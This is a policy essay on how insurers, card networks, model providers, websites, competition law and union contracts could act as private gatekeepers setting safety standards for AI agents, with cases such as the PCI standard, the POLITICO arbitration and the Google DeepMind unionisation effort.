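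ElevenLabs, the AI voice company, was the first to get insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Its policy covers the actions of voice agents that its customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The article doesn't name the insurers or give the most they would pay, so it is hard to judge how much they have at stake. A start-up called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk. It had raised only $10 million by October, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

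*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is a plan for a larger AI insurance market. Its lead author works for AIUC, and its contributors include staff of large insurers and AI companies, though not all of them endorse every claim. Under the plan, insurers would share data on incidents, reward certified customers and test agents regularly. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, would push them to adopt minimum standards. Policies made specifically for AI currently pay up to $50 million. According to the plan, cover could reach billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

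The plan also recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, because one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. This would protect insurers but leave a travel agency without cover for a fault it could not see or fix.

### What corporate customers can demand

A company that buys AI agents can refuse uncertified ones, and has reason to if it would be liable for their mistakes. Sellers appear to expect such demands. In *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, Stan (2026) describes the certificate of Lovable, an AI coding company, as aimed at corporate purchasing departments. According to Goldman, AIUC's chief executive compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which start-ups use to reassure large customers about security.

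But corporate customers, like travellers, mainly want to protect themselves and may not care whether an agent overloads airlines' websites. Governments are also large customers and could require a certificate in their contracts without passing a general AI law.

### The payment-card industry's rules

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is a private standard that companies enforce on millions of others. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council in 2006 to manage it. It sets rules for protecting card data, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, and the card networks enforce it through banks:

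1. A shop needs a bank to process its card payments, and its contract with the bank requires it to follow the standard.
2. The largest shops undergo a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor they hire. Most smaller ones fill in a questionnaire.
3. If a shop does not comply, the card network can fine the bank, which usually passes the cost on to the shop.
4. As a last resort, the shop loses the ability to accept cards.

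Merchants responded to this pressure. In late 2006, Visa announced fines of up to $25,000 a month for banks whose largest merchant customers did not comply, along with $20 million in rewards. By early 2008, Visa reported that more than three-quarters of the largest American merchants had met the standard. Nevada later wrote the standard into law.

Keeping shops compliant proved harder. Verizon, whose staff assess companies against the standard, found that the share fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. Many companies apparently prepared for the yearly assessment and then let their safeguards lapse.

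Certified companies also suffered some of the largest thefts. Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, had passed an assessment before it discovered that hackers had stolen data on more than 100 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and restored it within about two months, but let it keep processing payments in the meantime. Cutting off such a large processor would have hurt many innocent shops. Target, a large retailer, lost data on 40 million cards in late 2013, weeks after it was certified.

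Visa said in 2009 that no company had been fully compliant at the time of a breach. But an investigator who knows that a breach happened can nearly always find a broken rule. It is also difficult to measure how many thefts the standard prevents, because nearly every shop that takes cards must follow it, which leaves researchers few similar companies without it for comparison. The card industry's experience is therefore better evidence that exclusion can make companies adopt a private standard than that the standard makes them safe.

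### Card networks' rules for AI agents

Card networks could refuse payments from uncertified agents in the same way. They have a reason to control agents, because fraud and disputed purchases cost them and their banks money. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, which requires agents to register and be verified before they can pay. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an approved agent sign its requests so that a shop can tell it from a malicious bot.

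As announced, both schemes mainly check who the agent is and whether the customer authorised it to pay. An agent could meet both requirements and still book the wrong month. The networks could add a safety test later, since they already keep a register they can remove agents from. But they earn fees on purchases, so they may not want to turn many agents away. An agent can also avoid the schemes by typing its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page.

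### What model providers, cloud companies and websites can block

Three model providers account for more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. A provider can cut off an agent by closing its builder's account. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had banned a criminal who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Providers enforce their own terms of use, but they do not generally ask builders for an outside safety certificate. If they did, they would lose sales and might send builders to a less demanding competitor.

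Many agents run on computers rented from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer, but the customer can move elsewhere. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Trout and colleagues suggest a less drastic role, in which cloud and model providers give insurers data on how a customer has set up its agents. The insurer could then act on a problem without waiting for the next audit.

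Websites can refuse unidentified agents, and they have a reason to, because they bear some of the cost of automated visits, including heavier traffic and fraud. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Crawlers collect text for AI companies, but websites can use similar methods to block agents. An agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser is harder to block. Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025, after threatening legal action.

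### The agents that gatekeepers miss

Each gatekeeper can stop only the agents that need something from it:

| Type of agent | Gatekeepers it can avoid | Gatekeepers it may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on an open-weight model on private computers | Model and cloud providers | Card networks and websites |
| Built by a firm for its own use | Corporate customers | Model providers and the firm's insurer |
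| Run by a criminal | Insurers and corporate customers | Model providers and websites, if they recognise it |
| Supplied by a foreign company | Domestic insurers and cloud companies | Card networks and websites |

Open-weight models are the largest gap in model providers' ability to keep uncertified agents out. Once someone has downloaded such a model, its developer cannot take it back, and the user can retrain it to remove safeguards. An agent built on one still needs a way to pay if it buys things, but an agent that writes malicious code or sends fraudulent messages may not need to pay anyone.

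Large firms that build their own agents can also avoid outside insurers by using a captive, an insurance company that they own. Criminals will not apply for certificates, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurance cannot replace law enforcement.

Foreign governments can build alternatives to private gatekeepers, as Russia did with its ship registry. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, Russians could still use their cards at home because a national payment system processed the transactions.

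These gaps matter more if the agents outside the standard are also the most dangerous. Suppose 40% of agents are certified but cause only 10% of the harm, because careful firms were the first to apply. If certification cuts the harm those agents do by 30%, total harm falls by 3%:

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

If certified agents cause 10% of all harm and certification cuts that harm by 30%, the total falls by 3%. But if some users switch to uncertified agents to avoid the new limits, and this adds harm equal to 1% of the original total, the net reduction is only 2%. If the certified agents had instead caused half the harm, the same 30% cut would have reduced the total by 15% before any such switching. A certifier should therefore try to recruit the riskiest firms, even if it could sign up many more careful ones.

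### When a safety rule shuts out competitors

A gatekeeper with enough power to enforce a standard can also misuse that power. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing which agents enter its shop, but it also offers its own shopping agent and would benefit from keeping others out. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that the same technical restriction can both protect safety and exclude competitors. In their economic model, if platforms can refuse any agent, developers invest too little in agents because a platform might later block them. When users can send any agent they like, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

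Under the third arrangement, a platform must admit agents that meet a standard and may refuse the rest. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, this arrangement can do better than the other two, but the simulations use assumed numbers and do not estimate the effect in any real market. It would probably need a law, because a platform has little reason to give up its right to refuse agents that meet the standard.

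Competition law limits what gatekeepers can do together. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had denied its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to people who used the burner. The US Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. American courts allow some joint refusals to deal, but they are more suspicious when the companies involved control something that competitors need. Visa and Mastercard would therefore take on more legal risk if they agreed to refuse every agent without an AIUC-1 certificate than if each decided to do so separately.

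Insurers face a similar limit. American law exempts much of their business from federal competition rules, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), several US states accused insurers and reinsurers of using boycotts to force changes in the Insurance Services Office's standard liability policy, and the Supreme Court let part of the case continue. Reinsurers that jointly refused to deal with any insurer covering uncertified agents could face the same accusation, so each would be safer setting its own terms.

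A single company has more freedom in the United States, where courts rarely force a company to deal with a competitor. European authorities are stricter with dominant companies. In late 2025, Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, while its own Meta AI remained available in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained its systems. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while an investigation continued. A platform's requirement for safety certificates would be easier to defend if an independent body set the test and the platform's own agent also had to pass it.

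## What unions can win over AI agents at work

A firm that builds its own AI agent can avoid outside certifiers and most insurers, but it can't so easily avoid its own employees. Employees with a union contract may be able to restrict the agent even where the law does not. Unions have won AI clauses in film, journalism and universities, and one American union got two AI tools shut down. But most of these clauses protect members' jobs and pay, and by early December 2026 no leading AI laboratory had recognised a union.

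### How a contract stopped two AI tools

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union about pay and working conditions. In the United States, it usually works as follows:

1. The union and the employer negotiate the terms. If the talks fail, members can strike.
2. While the contract lasts, the union usually gives up the right to strike. In return, it can take disputes over the contract to an outside arbitrator.
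3. If the employer breaks a clause, the union files a formal complaint, called a grievance.
4. If management does not settle the grievance, the arbitrator decides it, and courts will generally enforce the decision.

A court can also compel an employer to take part in arbitration, as one in Ohio did after an employer refused to process grievances (Santiago, 2026, *Ohio court forces employer back to arbitration after union standoff*).

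Journalists at the American news company POLITICO have tested this process on AI. Under their first contract, ratified in 2024, management must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect their jobs. AI used in newsgathering must also follow the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two tools that broke these rules. One published live summaries of political events on the homepage without human editing. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers, some with "glaring errors".

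The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. After further negotiations, POLITICO agreed in 2026 to close the report-writing tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. These accounts come from the winning side, but the trade press also covered the ruling, for example in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025).

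Both tools only produced text, so they were not strictly AI agents, but the same clause would apply to an agent that changed journalists' work. The fifteen months between grievance and ruling would be a more serious problem with an agent, which could make thousands of unauthorised payments in that time. A contract for a travel agency's staff would therefore need a way to suspend the AI booking agent while the arbitrator considers the case.

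The POLITICO clause also protected readers, because journalists' reputations depend on accuracy. The union's lawyer argued that newsroom ethics are "an integral part of their labor rights". Other unions could make the same argument wherever an agent's errors damage the reputations of the people who work with it.

### What the Hollywood contracts cover

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and cannot force writers to use AI tools (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). The union also kept the right to challenge the use of writers' work to train AI, according to DLA Piper (2023).

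The 2026 renewal added little on AI. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says studios must now notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then "request discussion" of the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no right to refuse. Health insurance was a higher priority in the talks, and the union expects at least $321 million in extra contributions to its health fund. Negotiators have to choose what to press for, so protections for people outside the union would compete with members' health coverage.

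The actors also struck in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay for when studios make digital copies of performers. Their 2026 contract covers synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not based on one real actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that if a union member could play a role, a studio may give it to a synthetic performer only if doing so brings "significant additional value". The studio must notify the union, bargain with it and prove that value, and unresolved disputes can go to arbitration.

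How much the clause restrains studios will depend on what arbitrators accept as significant value. The union's leaders expect it to allow only a few unusual cases, while critics inside the union expect it to restrain studios very little. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union cannot strike over synthetic performers until 2030. *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90% of those who voted approved the contract, on a turnout of about 19%.

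A four-year contract gives both sides stability, but AI may change a great deal before either union can renegotiate. Union rights under a contract can also weaken when it ends. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, explained that it could not arbitrate claims that arose after its previous contract had terminated unless producers had separately agreed to arbitration.

### Jobs, pay and the safety of outsiders

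Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have some of the strongest terms on automation. They struck for three days in October 2024, and the six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce partly automated cranes but must guarantee jobs alongside them. These terms were written for port machinery, and it is less clear how they apply to an AI agent that schedules containers from an office.

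Other unions have won notice of new AI systems, a say in their use or a promise of no layoffs:

| Agreement | Main term on AI or automation | Whom it mainly protects | Known arbitration over a breach of the AI terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO journalists, 2024 | Notice, bargaining and human oversight | Staff and readers | Yes, and the union won |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 and 2026 | Disclosure of AI material, and no forced use of AI | Writers' work and pay | None |
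| Hollywood actors, 2026 | Limits on synthetic performers | Actors' work and pay | None |
| East Coast dockworkers, 2025 | No fully automated equipment | Dockworkers' jobs | None |
| ABC News staff | Notice, and no layoffs of current staff because of generative AI | Staff | None |
| Eastern Illinois University staff, 2026 | No layoffs as a direct result of generative AI | Staff | None |
| Kaiser Permanente health workers | A say in decisions about AI | Staff, and perhaps patients | None |

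Columbia Journalism Review, the source for the ABC News terms, adds that management must meet the union twice a year to discuss AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that an alliance of unions at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, negotiated a role for workers in decisions about AI. Nurses who can question a system before it is used on a ward may prevent harm to patients, though a say in the decision gives them less power than a veto would.

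The American Federation of Teachers (AFT 2026) quotes the Eastern Illinois clause and offers its local unions a template with a stronger right, the right to audit generative AI systems. This would let a union check an agent's permissions and logs without relying on management's account. Many public employees have yet to win any AI clause. *Professor Claude?* (Franklin 2026) describes university unions in Pennsylvania that were still seeking one in September. In Ontario, public-sector unions have brought AI proposals to contract talks, but an arbitration ruling showed that employers are resisting them (Canadian HR Reporter 2026, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*).

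A ban on layoffs has a large gap, because an employer can still give an AI agent the work of people who leave. Local 34-UNITE HERE's *Artificial University* calls this "passive automation". The union represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University and reports a slow loss of jobs as vacancies go unfilled. If a union has 4,000 members, 8% of them leave each year, and the employer replaces only half of those who leave, about 3,260 members remain after five years, although nobody has been laid off.

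### What staff demanded at Google DeepMind

Employees of AI companies could in principle influence an agent before any customer uses it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the contract and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that commitment from its website in February 2025.

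In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter of protest. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London then voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, as Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The vote covered only existing union members, not the whole staff of more than 1,000. The members wanted Google to restore its old commitment, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

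Google rejected the request for recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that the company told a news agency it had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". A ballot of about 1,200 staff had not yet been held by 1 December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) described management's position that a union could not bargain over which contracts or technologies employees work on.

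In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can require an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Other subjects need the employer's agreement. The law also presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it states in writing that it is. Staff could therefore win the ballot and still lack an enforceable right to refuse military work.

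Unions have so far won more through publicity than through bargaining. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and union supporter, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (interviewed in Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also publicised a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred staff for life from criticising the company. Researchers warned that the clause could silence people who knew of AI risks, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026). In November, Google told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause against those who criticise the company after leaving (Breese (2026), *‘Nice face of the devil’*).

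That concession matters for safety because former employees can warn outsiders about a dangerous agent with less fear of a lawsuit. But the protests did not stop the Pentagon contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner describes lobbying senior managers against it and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. A company that refuses such work can also lose business. When Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

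A new British law gives unions access to workplaces, and Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Britain has therefore strengthened unions' rights while taking a lighter approach to AI.

### Whether unions could set a minimum for all agents

Employees often notice an agent's mistakes before an auditor does. A reporter at the *Tacoma News Tribune* found a colleague's feature rewritten in much duller prose and republished without the colleague's byline. Phillips reports in *WHAT WE'RE READING* that the newspaper's owner, McClatchy, had fed the feature into a "Content Scaling Agent" that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The union made AI policy a central demand in its next contract campaign.

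A union contract can also fill a gap left by model providers and cloud companies, because it binds the employer whether its agent runs on Claude, a foreign company's service or an open-weight model on the employer's own servers. A travel agency's contract, for example, could require staff to approve large payments and give workers a right to stop unsafe work, like the one in the Bangladesh Accord. Like other private contracts, it would normally stay in force if an AI law were repealed.

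But most workers have no such contract. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionised, compared with 10% in other industries, according to government figures that Steinhorn cites. Even if every union in those occupations won a strict clause on agents, fewer than one in 25 of their workers would be protected. In France, only about a tenth of employees belong to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees, largely because the state extends agreements to firms that did not sign them. This wide coverage therefore depends on government support.

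Agents can also weaken the unions that try to restrict them. Suppose a strike costs a travel agency $100,000 a day when only its staff can make bookings. If an AI agent handles 80% of the bookings, the strike costs $20,000 a day, and the agency can hold out five times as long for the same loss. DeepMind's researchers are in a stronger position because the company would struggle to replace them. Some told Steinhorn they want a union now, before companies can claim AI is able to do their jobs too.

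The law makes it hard for workers with more power to help those with less. Since 1990, British law has banned strikes in support of another employer's workers. American law generally forbids unions from striking against one company to make it stop dealing with another. American travel agents therefore could not normally strike to make their employer drop a particular AI developer, unlike the dockworkers who boycott ships for the ITF in some countries.

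American law also restricts what an employer can promise a union. Since 1959 it has banned most clauses that commit an employer not to use another company's products. In 1967 the Supreme Court allowed an exception for clauses that preserve members' own work, in a case about carpenters who refused to install ready-fitted doors. By that reasoning, a clause that keeps an AI agent from taking over the staff's bookings is probably lawful, but one that rejects a developer's agent because it overloads airlines' websites would be more open to challenge. The law thus pushes unions towards protecting jobs, even if their members also want to protect outsiders.

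Those outsiders can't vote in the union or take part in its negotiations. Their interests coincided with the members' at POLITICO, but the two sometimes conflict. If an AI booking agent increases sales and bonuses by hiding cheaper fares, the staff may be glad to keep it. Customers would need a formal say in the rules, as environmental groups have in the FSC, or a regulator to represent them.

National federations do not present bargaining as a replacement for law. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, has 65 member unions representing nearly 15 million people. At its June 2026 convention, delegates from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA spoke in favour of a resolution on global AI standards, according to the union's *Summer 2026* (2026). The federation's technology institute also helped produce the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*,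 which argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI. The brief is part of a series on federal policy, so it asks the government to strengthen the unions that would do the bargaining.
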